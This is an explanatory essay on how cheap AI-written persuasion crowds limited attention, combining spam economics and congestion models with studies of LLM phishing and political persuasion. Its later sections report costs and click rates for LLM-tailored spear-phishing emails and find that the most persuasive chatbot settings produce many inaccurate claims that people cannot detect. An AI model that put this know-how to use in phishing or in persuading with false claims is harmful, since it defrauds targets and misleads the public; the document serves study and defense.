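# Attention saturation: what happens when persuasive content costs almost nothing to produce

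## Limited attention and the cost of reaching it

Attention saturation occurs when an audience receives more messages than its members can read, watch or answer. Many of these messages are persuasive, meaning that the sender wants the receiver to buy, believe, vote, hire, accept or click. Examples include television commercials, campaign leaflets, fraudulent emails and cover letters. Until recently, a person had to write each new message, and tailoring one to its reader took time. Large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems trained on text, can write, converse, summarize and classify. They now produce a short message for a cent or two at most, and related systems do much the same for images and voices, but readers have no more time than before.

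The economist Herbert Simon argued in a 1971 essay, excerpted at length in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015), that information uses up attention. He compared this to rabbits eating lettuce. A place with plenty of rabbits is short of lettuce, and in the same way "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention".

Simon also argued that most of the cost of information falls on the people who receive it. He suggested that friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the hours spent reading it. The totals alarmed them, though nobody canceled a subscription. The calculation looks worse for unwanted messages. If a million people each take three seconds to recognize and delete an email, they lose over 800 hours in total, whatever the sender spent. In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated that spam, meaning unsolicited bulk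 messages, costs American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and their merchants take in roughly $200 million in revenue worldwide.

Organizations tend to make the mistake of increasing the supply of information when attention is scarce. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, cites Simon's example of a foreign ministry whose teletype machines fell behind whenever there was a lot of world news. The ministry bought much faster printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials who read the dispatches, including the minister, could handle the larger volume.

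People were rationing their attention long before LLMs. Anderson and de Palma (2008), in *Information Congestion*, report that Americans threw away 46% of their bulk mail unopened. They also report that in a 2000 telephone survey, under 15% of respondents could name any advertisement from the last break in the program they were watching. Recall can understate an advertisement's effect, since an advertisement can work on someone who has forgotten it. Economists call it congestion when more messages arrive than the receiver chooses to examine.

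### Channels, and who controls them

In a push channel, the sender decides what arrives. Leaflets, for example, come through the letterbox whether or not anyone in the house wants them. In a pull channel, the receiver asks for something, such as by typing "plumber near me" into a search engine, and a ranking determines what appears.

Email and television also differ in who can limit the volume of messages. Email is an open-access channel, meaning that anyone with an address can send to it without the consent of an owner who limits volume. A television network is a gatekeeper, a company or body that controls entry to a channel and can limit, rank or charge for messages. Anderson and de Palma describe the network's trade-off. More commercials bring in more money per hour until they drive viewers away, and advertisers pay for viewers, so the network has a selfish reason to keep the breaks short.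 Nobody has the same reason to limit the messages sent to a mailbox. Each sender gains from one more message and ignores the attention it takes from the other senders' messages, much as each herder on a common pasture ignores the grass that one more cow eats.

Some channels mix the two arrangements. Anyone can publish a web page, but the search company decides whether it appears on the first screen of results or the fortieth.

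### What a sender pays for

A sender has to make a message, deliver it and get it noticed. For a charity appeal by post, that takes a copywriter's time, printing and stamps, and something that persuades the householder to open the envelope. Senders often forget to budget for getting noticed because no one bills them for it. They still spend money or time on it, through better placement, repeated sending or the long wait to build a reputation.

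AI has reduced the cost of producing persuasive messages more than the cost of getting people's attention. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) found that conversations with a chatbot shifted survey respondents' views on policy about as much as ordinary campaign material did. Each conversation cost around $0.05 to run, but $2.64 once the cost of getting a voter into it was included, so computing made up about 2% of the total. The paper estimates that gaining one vote this way costs $48 to $53, against about $100 for conventional campaign persuasion. Those figures assume that a voter drawn into a chat is persuaded as much as a survey participant who had agreed to take part, which may well be optimistic.

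### The break-even conversion rate

How many messages a sender finds worth sending depends on the conversion rate, the share of messages sent that produce the response the sender wants. Suppose each message costs *c*, and each response brings a profit of *m* before counting the cost of the messages. A sender who sends *N* messages at conversion rate *p* spends *Nc* and earns *Npm*. The campaign pays when *pm* is at least *c*, so the break-even conversion rate is

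*p\** = *c* / *m*

A sender breaks even when the profit from responses equals the cost of sending the messages. If the cost per message halves, the sender can break even with half as many responses. This calculation leaves out the receivers' time, so a campaign can be profitable even if it irritates nearly everyone it reaches.

In *The Economics of Spam*, Rao and Reiley used this calculation to compare advertising media, assuming a profit of $50 per sale. They give break-even rates for web display advertising and two kinds of spam. The table below shows the cost per thousand messages derived from these rates, along with a recomputed figure for post.

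| Channel | Cost per thousand messages | Break-even conversion rate at $50 per sale | One sale in every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct mail | $250 to $1,000 | 0.5% to 2% | 50 to 200 |
| Premium web display ads | $5 | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Standard web display ads | $1 | 0.002% | 50,000 |
| Spam bought from a spammer | $0.10 | 0.0002% | 500,000 |
| Spam sent through a rented botnet | $0.03 | 0.00006% | 1.7 million |

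The published text mistakenly says direct mail needs a conversion rate of "at least 2 percent". Mailing a thousand people costs between $250 and $1,000, or $0.25 to $1 each, and dividing by $50 gives 0.5% to 2%, so 2% is the top of the range. The main comparison still holds, because spam sent through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) can survive on a conversion rate thousands of times lower than direct mail can. Spam does convert at rates of one in millions.

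Telemarketing is harder to place in the table because the cost of a call depends mostly on the caller's wages. But the formula can also be reversed, since multiplying the conversion rate by the profit per sale gives the most a sender can afford to spend per message. MarketingCharts' *Direct Mail Tops Email For Response Rates; Costs Per Lead Similar*, summarizing a 2012 industry survey, gives a response rate of 8.21% for telephone calls to people who were not yet customers. If each response were worth $50, a company could spend up to $4.10 on a call. The response rate for letters to such people was 1.28%, which would cover $0.64 per letter, in the middle of the direct mail range. A response is often only an inquiry, so the real ceilings are lower, and cold mailing at $50 a sale looks like a marginal business. The median conversion rate for email was 0.03%, which would still cover 1.5 cents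 per message, 150 times what spam cost to buy.

### A tailored pitch, before and after AI

Suppose instead that a freelance designer looks up a small firm, notes what is wrong with its website and writes a message just for the owner. If this takes fifteen minutes at $20 an hour, it costs $5, plus $0.05 to find the address and send the email. With the profit still at $50, the designer needs a conversion rate of 5.05/50, or about 10%, to break even. Even the telephone, the best channel for reaching strangers in the MarketingCharts figures, has a lower rate than that. So the designer writes only to the few firms that look really promising.

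If an LLM does the research and writing for $0.001, the total cost drops to $0.051 and the break-even response rate to about 0.1%. Firms that were nowhere near worth a letter are now worth one, both to this designer and to every other designer with the same idea.

Measured costs are higher than $0.001 per email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) puts a fraudulent email tailored from the target's social media posts at $0.002 to $0.004, while *SpearBot* (2024) reports $0.13 to $0.15. Both papers used the same rates, $10 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments by which providers bill), so falling prices don't explain the difference. SpearBot's emails cost more because each went through rounds of drafting and criticism, which took about 7,600 tokens for an average message to a student. Among the best models, Willison (2026) lists OpenAI's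 GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those prices, a 500-token prompt and a 300-token email cost 1.6 cents, not counting any tokens the model uses for reasoning.

| Who or what writes the pitch | Writing cost | Break-even rate with $0.05 delivery and $50 profit |
|---|---|---|
| A person, fifteen minutes | $5.00 | 10.1% |
| SpearBot, with repeated drafts | $0.15 | 0.40% |
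| GPT-6.2 Astra, one draft | $0.016 | 0.13% |
| An LLM at the assumed price | $0.001 | 0.10% |
| Free writing | $0 | 0.10% |

Once writing a message costs less than a cent or two, making it cheaper hardly matters. Delivery costs set a floor of 0.1%, and further progress in AI cannot get the sender below it unless delivery also gets cheaper or the messages get better at getting responses.

A sender also has to spread the cost of building the system over all *N* messages. If that cost is *F*, the break-even rate becomes (*c* + *F*/*N*)/*m*. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) estimated that a tool that writes and sends tailored fraud emails takes about 260 hours to develop. At $20 an hour that is $5,200, or roughly $1 a message for 5,000 targets and five cents for 100,000. It also estimated that AI overtook human experts at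 around 5,000 targets, the size of a local community or a mid-sized company, under every assumption about returns tested. AI was not always profitable at that size, since the break-even point ranged from 2,859 to 54,123 targets. Small senders therefore gain less from AI than the per-message price suggests, at least until they can buy a ready-made tool.

Free writing saves bulk spammers almost nothing. A spammer who pays $5 for one template and sends it to ten million people spends $0.0000005 per message on writing, under 2% of the $0.00003 it costs to deliver each message through a rented botnet. Having an LLM compose a fresh email for each target, at $0.001, would make every message about 34 times as expensive. That would be profitable only if tailoring multiplied the conversion rate by more than that, which it may for some frauds. AI mainly lowers the cost of tailored messages, which used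 to stand out because someone had plainly taken trouble over them.

### Judging a defense

Receivers and gatekeepers have faced similar problems before. Advertisers filled newspapers, airwaves and streets until audiences learned to ignore the ads. Email and phone spammers exploited nearly free delivery, and mail providers, phone companies and regulators responded with filters, blocklists and laws. Website owners designed pages to rank higher in search results, and search companies kept changing their ranking methods to demote those pages.

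All three contests produced defenses that worked for a while at modest volume. A defense that scales must pass three tests. First, the money and receiver's time spent on each message must stay flat or fall as volume grows. A secretary who sorts the mail by hand fails, because twice the mail takes twice the hours. Simon had a version of this test for any new office or computer system, which eases the load on everyone else only if it takes in more information than it passes on.

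The defense must also keep working after senders adapt to it. A filter that blocks the name of a drug stops working when spammers misspell the name. Rao and Reiley criticize advocates of several anti-spam policies for often assuming that spammers won't adapt.

A good defense must also lose few wanted messages. Someone who never opens anything from a stranger has a free defense that is very hard to wear down, but misses job offers along with the junk. These losses, called false positives, are easy to overlook because the receiver seldom learns of them. In a 2013 online discussion of *The Economics of Spam*, a trader described customers who ordered through the shop's website and then never answered the email asking them to confirm. Some had presumably changed their minds, but the trader suspected that spam filters had often blocked the message, and offered to pay postage on every email if that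 would get it through.

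## A model of crowded attention when sending is nearly free

The conversion rate in the break-even calculation depends in practice on what other senders and readers do, so a sender can't look it up. A designer who can make a living from one reply per thousand emails will get fewer once every other designer has written to the same firms, and fewer still once the owners stop opening such emails. In *Information Congestion*, Anderson and de Palma model how senders and readers respond to each other in this way, and school algebra is enough to work through the model.

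### The senders and the reader

The model has one typical receiver and a great many potential senders. Each sender has one message to send and sells something unrelated to what the others sell, so senders compete for the receiver's attention but not for the same sale. Senders are ranked by the profit each would expect if the receiver examined the message, from the most profitable at θ = 0 to the least profitable at θ = 1. The expected profit at rank θ is π(θ), which allows for the chance that the receiver reads the message and isn't interested. Sending a message costs every sender γ.

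Since the cost is the same for all, the senders who write are always the ones at the front. If a share *n* of them write, the last to do so is the sender at θ = *n*. The receiver examines an amount φ, on the same scale, so *n* = 0.6 and φ = 0.15 means that six in ten potential senders write and the receiver examines a quarter of what arrives. The receiver can't tell from the outside which message is which, so each has the same chance, φ/*n*, of getting read. The last sender just breaks even:

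(φ/*n*) π(*n*) = γ

This is the earlier break-even condition with crowding built into the conversion rate.

The receiver gains a benefit s(θ) from examining the message at θ and spends effort C(φ), which climbs more steeply the more there is to read. Someone picking blindly can expect from the next message only the average benefit of the whole pile. So the receiver goes on until the effort of one more message, written C′(φ), equals that average:

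C′(φ) = average of s(θ) over the messages sent

If the mail runs out first, the receiver reads everything. In equilibrium both conditions hold. The senders correctly expect how much of the mail gets read, and the receiver correctly expects what kind of messages it contains.

### Three sending costs

The paper leaves the functions general. As a numerical example, let π(θ) and s(θ) both equal 1 − θ, and let C(φ) = 2.5φ². I chose these functions for convenience, and they don't describe a real mailbox.

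The average benefit of the messages from 0 to *n* is then 1 − *n*/2, and the effort of one more message is 5φ. Setting the two equal gives φ = 0.2 − 0.1*n*. Putting that into the senders' condition gives

(0.2 − 0.1*n*)(1 − *n*) = γ*n*, or *n*² − (3 + 10γ)*n* + 2 = 0

and the smaller root is the share of senders who write. The formula applies while the receiver leaves something unread. That stops at φ = *n*, where *n* = 0.2/1.1 = 0.182 and the sending cost is 1 − 0.182 = 0.818. The receiver's net benefit is φ times the average benefit, less the effort. That comes to 5φ² − 2.5φ² = 2.5φ².

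| Sending cost γ | Senders who write, *n* | Messages read, φ | Share of messages read | Receiver's net benefit | Senders' combined profit | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.818 | 0.182 | 0.182 | 100% | 0.083 | 0.017 | 0.099 |
| 0.1 | 0.586 | 0.141 | 24% | 0.050 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| 0.01 | 0.916 | 0.108 | 12% | 0.029 | 0.050 | 0.079 |

From the top row to the bottom, the number of messages rises fivefold and the receiver reads 40% fewer. Reading fewer makes sense because the average message has got worse, but the receiver's net benefit still falls by 64%. A receiver who kept reading as many messages as before would do even worse, with a net benefit of about 0.013.

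Senders as a group gain, though the best of them lose. At the high cost, the sender at the front of the line paid 0.818 and was certain to be read, which left a profit of 0.182. At the low cost, the same sender pays almost nothing but has only a 12% chance of being read, for an expected profit of 0.108. Everyone in the front 8% of the line would prefer the high cost. Making sending about eighty times cheaper reduces the channel's total value, counting both sides, by a fifth.

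The same arithmetic explains why some people get more junk than others. If a household is worth ten times as much to every sender, they send it as much mail as they would if it cost a tenth as much to reach. Lucrative addresses therefore sit further down the table, with fuller mailboxes and a smaller share read.

*The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) models people building apps with AI, and reaches a bleaker result for senders by assuming they are all alike. Each builder pays a fixed cost *k* to build and earns *p* per unit of attention. Total attention is fixed, and newcomers enter until nobody makes a profit. Each builder then gets exactly *k*/*p* units of attention, however large the audience. If AI cuts the cost of building by 90%, the attention each builder gets also falls by 90%. Senders in Anderson and de Palma's model keep some profit because they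 differ.

### What each side ignores

The model has two externalities, meaning effects on others that the person deciding does not bear. One is the common-pasture problem among senders. The other comes from the receiver, who decides when to stop reading without considering the profit that senders lose on unread mail.

A small tax on sending helps with the sender's side of the problem. Suppose a message costs 0.01 to send and a tax adds 0.09. Senders then face a price of 0.1 and behave as in the middle row. The receiver's net benefit rises from 0.029 to 0.050. Senders' profit falls from 0.050 to 0.041, but the tax raises 0.053, which is more than enough to compensate them. The total, including tax revenue, is 0.144, compared with 0.079 without the tax. Raising the tax further increases the total until the price reaches 0.818, at which point the receiver reads every message and the total is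 0.246.

That is the most a tax alone can do. The true optimum in the example has 28% of senders writing and the receiver reading every message, for a total of 0.283. But reading the last of those messages would take 1.42 in effort for an expected benefit of 0.86, so the receiver would have to be paid to read it. Anderson and de Palma point out that people could collect the money and falsely claim to have read the message. Media companies reward attention in other ways. Television networks buy better programs, and radio stations announce prizes for people who are still listening.

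The tax does harm when there is no congestion. At a sending cost of 0.9, only a tenth of the senders write, and the receiver reads every message. One more message would be worth 0.9 to the receiver and take 0.5 of effort to read, but its sender ignores that gain and doesn't write. A tax would deter more messages like this one, so the right policy would be a subsidy. Whether to charge for messages therefore depends on whether people already leave some unread, and the answer may differ between bulk email and letters from a hospital.

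### Leaving, banning and charging

Some messages annoy people before they are read, as a ringing telephone does. If each message imposes a nuisance ω on its recipient, and ω differs between people, a person stays on the channel only if the net benefit from reading exceeds ω times the number of messages received. In the example, people stay only if ω is below 0.45 at the highest sending cost, 0.085 at the middle one and 0.032 at the lowest, so only the most tolerant remain when sending is cheap.

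Letting people opt out is always at least as good as banning the messages, because the people who stay gain from them and so do the senders who reach them. But according to Anderson and de Palma, too many people leave, since each considers their own annoyance and not the senders' lost profit. At the middle cost, everyone with a nuisance between 0.085 and 0.156 opts out, although recipients and senders together would be better off if they stayed. Allowing people to opt out can even be worse than free access if senders lose a lot of profit when people who were only slightly annoyed leave.

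The result that too many people leave the channel depends on counting a sender's full profit as a gain to society. That is fair for a seller of garden furniture, but a fraudster's profit is the victim's loss. The model rules this out by assuming that a receiver can always walk away with nothing lost. I would not expect the result to hold on a channel full of fraud, where too few people may be leaving.

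If the people who hate sales calls are also the least likely to buy, their leaving makes the remaining numbers more valuable to call, so the people who stay each get more calls.

Receivers could instead set a price for reaching them, as Ayres and Nalebuff proposed in a 2003 newspaper article. Alternatively, a monopoly gatekeeper, such as a phone company, could set one price for everybody. Both would charge enough to eliminate congestion. If a message has an even chance of being read, its sender will pay twice as much to be sure it is read, so whoever sets the price can halve the volume, earn the same revenue and save on delivery. In the example, where sending a message costs 0.01 and there is no nuisance, both would charge 0.818. Receivers would keep the 0.147 left after delivery costs if they set the price, and the gatekeeper would keep it otherwise.

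A gatekeeper and personal prices lead to different outcomes when messages are a nuisance. The gatekeeper ignores the nuisance, so it lets in too many messages when the nuisance is large. A receiver who sets a personal price takes the full nuisance into account, but charges a high price, as any monopolist would, and lets in too few. Anderson and de Palma therefore find that the gatekeeper does better when nuisance is moderate, and personal prices do better when it is very small or very large.

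When sending is nearly free, the gatekeeper in the example has an advantage only if the nuisance is between 0.54 and 0.86 per message, and that advantage never adds more than about 2% to the total. It also requires people who can't leave, because anyone who suffers more than 0.45 per message would rather give up the channel than accept the gatekeeper's terms. The better argument for a gatekeeper is that it can spend money to make the channel worth attending to, which no individual receiver can do.

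### Where the assumptions give way

In the example, the most profitable senders also offer the most to the reader. This is reasonable for ordinary goods, since nobody profits unless somebody wants to buy. But suppose a pushy subscription offer earns its sender 1 if read and gives the reader 0.1, while a notice from a local repair shop earns 0.6 and gives the reader 0.8. The notice is worth more in total, 1.4 against 1.1. If there are plenty of subscription sellers, they keep sending until their expected return equals the sending cost. The repair shop, with the same chance of being read, would get back only 60% of what it spends, so it doesn't send the notice.

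Anderson and de Palma call this Gresham's law of junk mail, after the rule that bad money drives out good. If opening the first envelope takes more effort than 0.1, nobody opens anything and the channel stops working. A tax doesn't solve the problem, because the senders who can pay it are still the subscription sellers.

The less profitable senders may also be the useful ones throughout the line. In the paper's example, the more profitable half of senders offer the reader nothing and the other half offer a value of 1. If sending costs more than one eighth of the best sender's profit, the channel shuts down because only the useless senders can afford to write. Below that level the channel can work, since the useful senders write too and people have a reason to read. Cheaper sending is therefore good in this example, and raising the cost could make the channel collapse.

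Blind picking is another strong assumption, since most people glance at an envelope or a subject line. Anderson and de Palma allow for this by letting the receiver throw out the plainly uninteresting messages and pick blindly from the rest. Their conclusions about taxes still hold. In the example, if the receiver can bin half the mail at a glance when sending costs 0.1, the receiver's net benefit rises from 0.050 to 0.138. But the share of senders who write also rises, from 59% to 82%, because the messages that remain are more likely to be read. Better filters may raise the total amount of spam for the same reason.

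How far attention shrinks is an open question. Hefti and Heinke (2015), in *On the economics of superabundant information and scarce attention*, sort the economic literature partly by whether models treat attention as a fixed capacity or let people adjust it. The limited evidence favors a nearly fixed capacity, at least over an evening. Jinushi (2023), in *Costly Advertising and Information Congestion*, cites a 2006 study in which people recalled 1.1 advertisements out of three in light clutter and 1.4 out of nine in heavy clutter. Tripling the number of advertisements hardly changed the number recalled, whereas the example assumes a 40% drop. But recall during one program is weak evidence about people who have had years to give up on a channel, so the example's decline may be a fair guide to the long run.

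Senders also often sell the same thing. American households received just over six billion credit card offers in 2005, and 0.3% of them drew a response. If people open envelopes at random and opening each takes effort, nobody opens a second to compare, so every card company can charge the monopoly price. More mailings then only divide a fixed profit, and any rise in postage is a gain. This case is extreme, since people do open several envelopes. When sellers compete on both price and attention, Anderson and de Palma, in *Competition for attention in the information (overload) age*, still find too much advertising overall.

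### Senders who know their readers

In the basic model, senders can't tell which receivers their messages are more likely to interest. Van Zandt (2004), in *Information Overload in a Network of Targeted Communication*, studied senders who know something about each receiver. Raising the cost of sending then shifts sorting from receivers to senders, who know what is in their own messages. When sending costs little, a tax on messages benefits all senders if the revenue is returned to them in equal lump sums, or even without a refund if they know their receivers well enough.

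Suppose a fishing shop and a wool shop share a mailing list of two people, an angler and a knitter, who each read only one message. A shop earns 10 if its natural customer reads its message and 2 if the other person does. Each message costs 0.1 to send. Both shops write to both people, each message has an even chance of being read, and each shop makes an average profit of 5 + 1 − 0.2 = 5.8. With a tax of 1.5 per message, writing to the wrong person would cost 1.6 and bring in at most 1 on average, so each shop writes only to its own customer. Its message is certain to be read, and its profit rises to 10 − 1.6 = 8.4. The angler and the knitter are better off too.

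If the shops can't tell the angler from the knitter, each shop still writes to both despite the tax and earns a net 2.8. Without a rebate, the tax leaves the shops with less money.

LLMs make it cheap to find out who the anglers are, which should help but may not be enough. Hefti and Liu (2020), in *Targeted information and limited attention*, find that when attention is limited, firms that could target perfectly may still choose to advertise to everyone.

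### Sending the same thing again

So far each sender has written once. Anderson and de Palma (2010), in *Shouting to be heard in advertising*, let senders repeat themselves, with the receiver's attention fixed. If the receiver reads a share φ/*n* of the messages, a sender who sends ℓ copies gets through at least once with probability

1 − (1 − φ/*n*)^ℓ

Each extra copy adds less than the one before, since it matters only if all the earlier ones failed. A sender adds copies until the next one would not cover its cost.

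Under this rule, with the earlier figures, one copy is enough when the receiver reads everything. At a sending cost of 0.1, with 24% of messages read, the most profitable sender would want to send four copies. At 0.01, with 12% read, it would want to send twenty, and would then get through 92% of the time. These figures leave out other senders' responses. Others will also send more copies, which will lower the share read again, so the table's bottom row looks optimistic.

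With the same costs and the same attention, there may be one equilibrium with many senders who each write a few times, and another with fewer senders who each write much more. Every sender earns less in the second, but none can do better by changing only its own behavior. The two cannot both exist if a message costs at least a quarter of the best sender's profit, since then nobody wants to send twice. When sending is nearly free, a message costs far less than that, so both equilibria remain possible.

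Raising the price can therefore help even the senders who pay it, without any of the money being returned to them. Suppose that 100 active senders send 500 messages between them and the receiver reads 100, so each message has a 20% chance of being read. The least profitable sender earns 1 if read and just covers a cost of 0.2 per message. A sender that earns 3 if read sends five copies, has a 67% chance of being read, and makes an expected profit of about 1.02. If the cost rises to 1, each sender sends one copy and the receiver reads all 100. The second sender's profit rises to 3 − 1 = 2, and the least profitable sender still makes zero. This holds if the receiver has enough attention to read one message from every active sender.

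A cap on copies has some of the same effect, but the heaviest senders may be worse off because they can no longer send enough copies to be almost certain of being read.

Jinushi doubts that a single price increase will be enough. A surcharge may push out the small senders while the big ones go on repeating themselves, and once the contest is intense enough, there may be no fixed surcharge that produces an efficient outcome. The paper proposes raising the cost until nobody wants to send, then lowering it slowly until congestion first reappears. In theory this works from any starting point, but it involves shutting the channel for a while, which is hard to imagine for email. Jinushi's alternative is to pay for everyone's first message, so that the crowd of first messages makes a second one not worth sending. That uses public money indefinitely, and many of those messages still go unread.

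### Content that gets in everyone's way

An unread message in the basic model costs the receiver nothing. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*, drop that assumption for AI-made content in general. A consumer with taste θ for quality, who pays *p* for an item of quality *q*, gets

θ*q* − *p* − β ln(1 + η*D*)

where *D* is the total volume of AI content, β measures how much the clutter bothers people and η sets the scale. Everyone pays the last term, including people who buy only human work, because they have to search through the rest to find it.

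In the simulations, when β is 0.5, total welfare rises steadily as AI content spreads. With a larger β, it rises and then falls, and the fall is steep once β reaches about 2.5. In the paper's baseline comparison, welfare rises from 0.264 to 0.952, mostly because people who couldn't afford human-made content can now buy something.

The tax that corrects for the clutter is βη/(1 + η*D*) per item, which shrinks as *D* grows. With η at 1, the tax is β on the first item and β/2 once *D* reaches 1. It shrinks because the logarithm makes the first AI content do the most damage. If clutter instead does little harm until people suddenly give up on a channel, the tax should rise with volume.

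Nobody has measured β. Zhang and Zhang set it at 2.0 to produce the rise and fall, and they used a search program to find settings in which some human creators survive, so the simulated survival rate of 18% largely results from that search. They also fix AI quality at 65% of human quality, based on the market in late 2025, which is probably now their most outdated assumption.

### If AI makes the messages better

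AI could also improve the messages themselves, and the effect depends on whether senders or readers benefit. Suppose it makes every message ten times as profitable for its sender but no more useful to the reader, for instance by making it more persuasive. In the senders' condition, multiplying π by ten has the same effect as dividing γ by ten, so more persuasive messages crowd the channel exactly as cheaper ones do. The table starts from the middle row of the earlier one, and its third line shows this case.

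| Change | Senders who write, *n* | Messages read, φ | Receiver's net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (sending cost 0.1) | 0.586 | 0.141 | 0.050 |
| Cost falls to 0.01 | 0.916 | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| Cost stays at 0.1, senders' profit ×10 | 0.916 | 0.108 | 0.029 |
| Cost falls to 0.01, benefit to reader +33% | 0.934 | 0.141 | 0.050 |
| Cost falls to 0.01, benefit to reader doubles | 0.954 | 0.209 | 0.109 |
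| Cost falls to 0.01, benefit to reader halves | 0.852 | 0.057 | 0.008 |

A tenfold fall in cost doesn't harm the reader if messages also become a third more useful. A pitch from someone who has looked at your website may well be that much more useful than a form letter. If messages become twice as useful, the reader is better off than at any cost in the first table, even with more mail than ever. One would expect the halving instead if tailoring mainly makes worthless offers harder to recognize.

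AI might also improve weak messages more than strong ones. In the first table, the reader lost out because each newcomer's message was worse than those already in the pile. If AI brought the weakest messages up to the standard of the best, so that each was worth 1 to the reader, the reader would examine 0.2 and gain 0.1 at any sending cost low enough to fill the pile. Congestion would then harm only the senders.

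Or AI could make reading easier. Halving the effort of reading at a cost of 0.01 brings the reader's net benefit to 0.055, slightly above its level before sending got cheaper. But if an assistant reads on someone's behalf, senders can write for the assistant too.

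## What AI changes: cost, tailoring and persuasive power

Messages that are more persuasive crowd a channel just as cheaper ones do, so the persuasiveness of AI's messages matters as much as their low cost. An LLM can write a message cheaply, tailor it to one reader, or answer that reader in a live conversation. Researchers have tested all three, mostly in politics and in phishing (emails that trick people into clicking a link or giving up a password).

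### Cheaper writing

Using AI only to make messages cheaper to write seems to have little effect on how many people respond. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent harmless imitation phishing emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its security training. A week earlier, the university had told everyone to delete anything suspicious. A generic email written by an LLM drew clicks from 3.7% of recipients, compared with 4.1% for a generic email written by a human.

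The comparison is rough, because one email invited people to a survey while the other asked them to reset a password, and the university had already used the human template in training. But it gives no evidence that an LLM's bulk email works better than a person's. Bulk senders, whose writing costs were already tiny, therefore gain little in either costs or returns.

### Fitting the message to the reader

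Czybik and colleagues also had LLMs tailor emails using public web information about each recipient. Of 3,310 such emails, 330 (10.0%) got a click. A researcher who spent seven minutes on each email got 24 clicks from 99 delivered emails, or 24.2%. The LLM's emails cost about $0.03 each, while seven minutes of work costs $2.33 at $20 an hour, the rate assumed earlier for the freelance designer. A click therefore cost about $0.30 from the LLM and $9.60 from the researcher.

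The paper reports that tailoring almost tripled the click rate, but it probably came closer to doubling it. The tailored emails went only to people with some public information about them, while most of the generic emails went to people with none, who tended to click less. Among recipients with public information, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails, depending on the email and how much information there was.

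Having more information about someone didn't make the tailored emails more effective. People with a little or a moderate amount of public information clicked on 12.7% and 12.1% of them, respectively. People with the most public information clicked on about 6%, perhaps because they were warier. The LLMs also tended to paraphrase long profiles, which left the emails with fewer concrete details.

The researchers had put their server on the university's list of approved senders, so the click rates apply only to emails that get through. This may make little difference, since the university's filter flagged only one of 3,949 emails when it did examine them.

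In a smaller experiment, the LLM did as well as human experts at writing phishing emails. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues sent each of 101 people one of four kinds of email. Ordinary scam emails got clicks from 12% of recipients, emails by human experts from 54%, fully automated AI emails from 54%, and AI emails with some human help from 56%. With about 25 people in each group, one click changes the rate by about four percentage points, so the experiment is too small to rank the last three. It does show a large gap between tailored emails and ordinary ones.

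The volunteers had signed up for "targeted marketing emails" and given their university and field of work, which probably explains why they clicked much more often than staff who had just had security training. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation makes large phishing campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

Tailoring had much less effect in political argument. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, paid UK adults to discuss political issues with an LLM that argued for an assigned position. The experiments covered 707 issues and 19 models and collected 76,977 responses. Participants rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation. Their agreement rose by an average of 9.4 points compared with people who had no persuasive conversation. Giving the model the person's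 opinions and reasons, or training it on personal details such as age and party, added 0.43 points on average, and no tailoring method added more than one point.

The contrast may arise because the paid participants had already agreed to read. The recipient of an email first has to open it, and is more likely to do so if it mentions their project. If so, tailoring is better at getting attention than at persuading, and it takes that attention from other senders. Once every email mentions the reader's project, the advantage should shrink.

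### Answering back

Conversation increased persuasion more than tailoring did. In the same experiments, a 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by about 7 points, and a chat with the same model shifted it by about 10. The table shows the other factors Hackenburg and colleagues found to increase persuasion.

| Change | Points added to the shift in opinion |
|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
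| Chat instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| Picking the best of several candidate replies, open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Picking the best of several candidate replies, leading commercial models | 0.6 |
| Tailoring to the person | 0.4 |

A second model, trained on earlier chats to predict which reply would change the most minds, chose among the candidate replies. With its help, a small open model that can run on a laptop became as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Anyone who can get people to chat with a model can therefore build a persuasive one without a large AI company's cooperation.

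Telling the model to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive than telling it to use storytelling or other psychological techniques. Two of those techniques, appealing to the listener's moral values and a listening-based method that doorstep canvassers use, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.30 points of persuasion. The researchers estimate that a chatbot with all the most persuasive settings would shift opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who started out opposed. It would make about 22 checkable claims per chat, and about 30% of them would be inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

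In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued with people about conspiracy theories they believed. It became clearly less persuasive only when the researchers told it not to use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference. Neither did asking the AI to be brief, which halved its word count and cut the number of claims by about a third.

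That last result doesn't rule out that each claim adds something. A third fewer claims means about nine fewer, and at 0.30 points each, that would be a loss of under three points. The experiment's margin of error was about four points either way, so it could have missed a loss of that size.

Quantity also explains how AI out-persuades people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared humans and AI models in arguments with 6,923 people. The models shifted opinion by about 12.9 points, random online workers by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The debaters had picked the issues and were paid to prepare for about eight hours. Another eight hours of coaching against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

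The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. AI's advantage therefore depends on readers willing to take in long replies. Even the limited AI had a 14-minute conversation to work in, which is more time than someone deleting unwanted texts is likely to give.

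People also couldn't tell which claims were false. The share of false claims was almost unrelated to whether people thought their partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims persuaded about as well as true ones.

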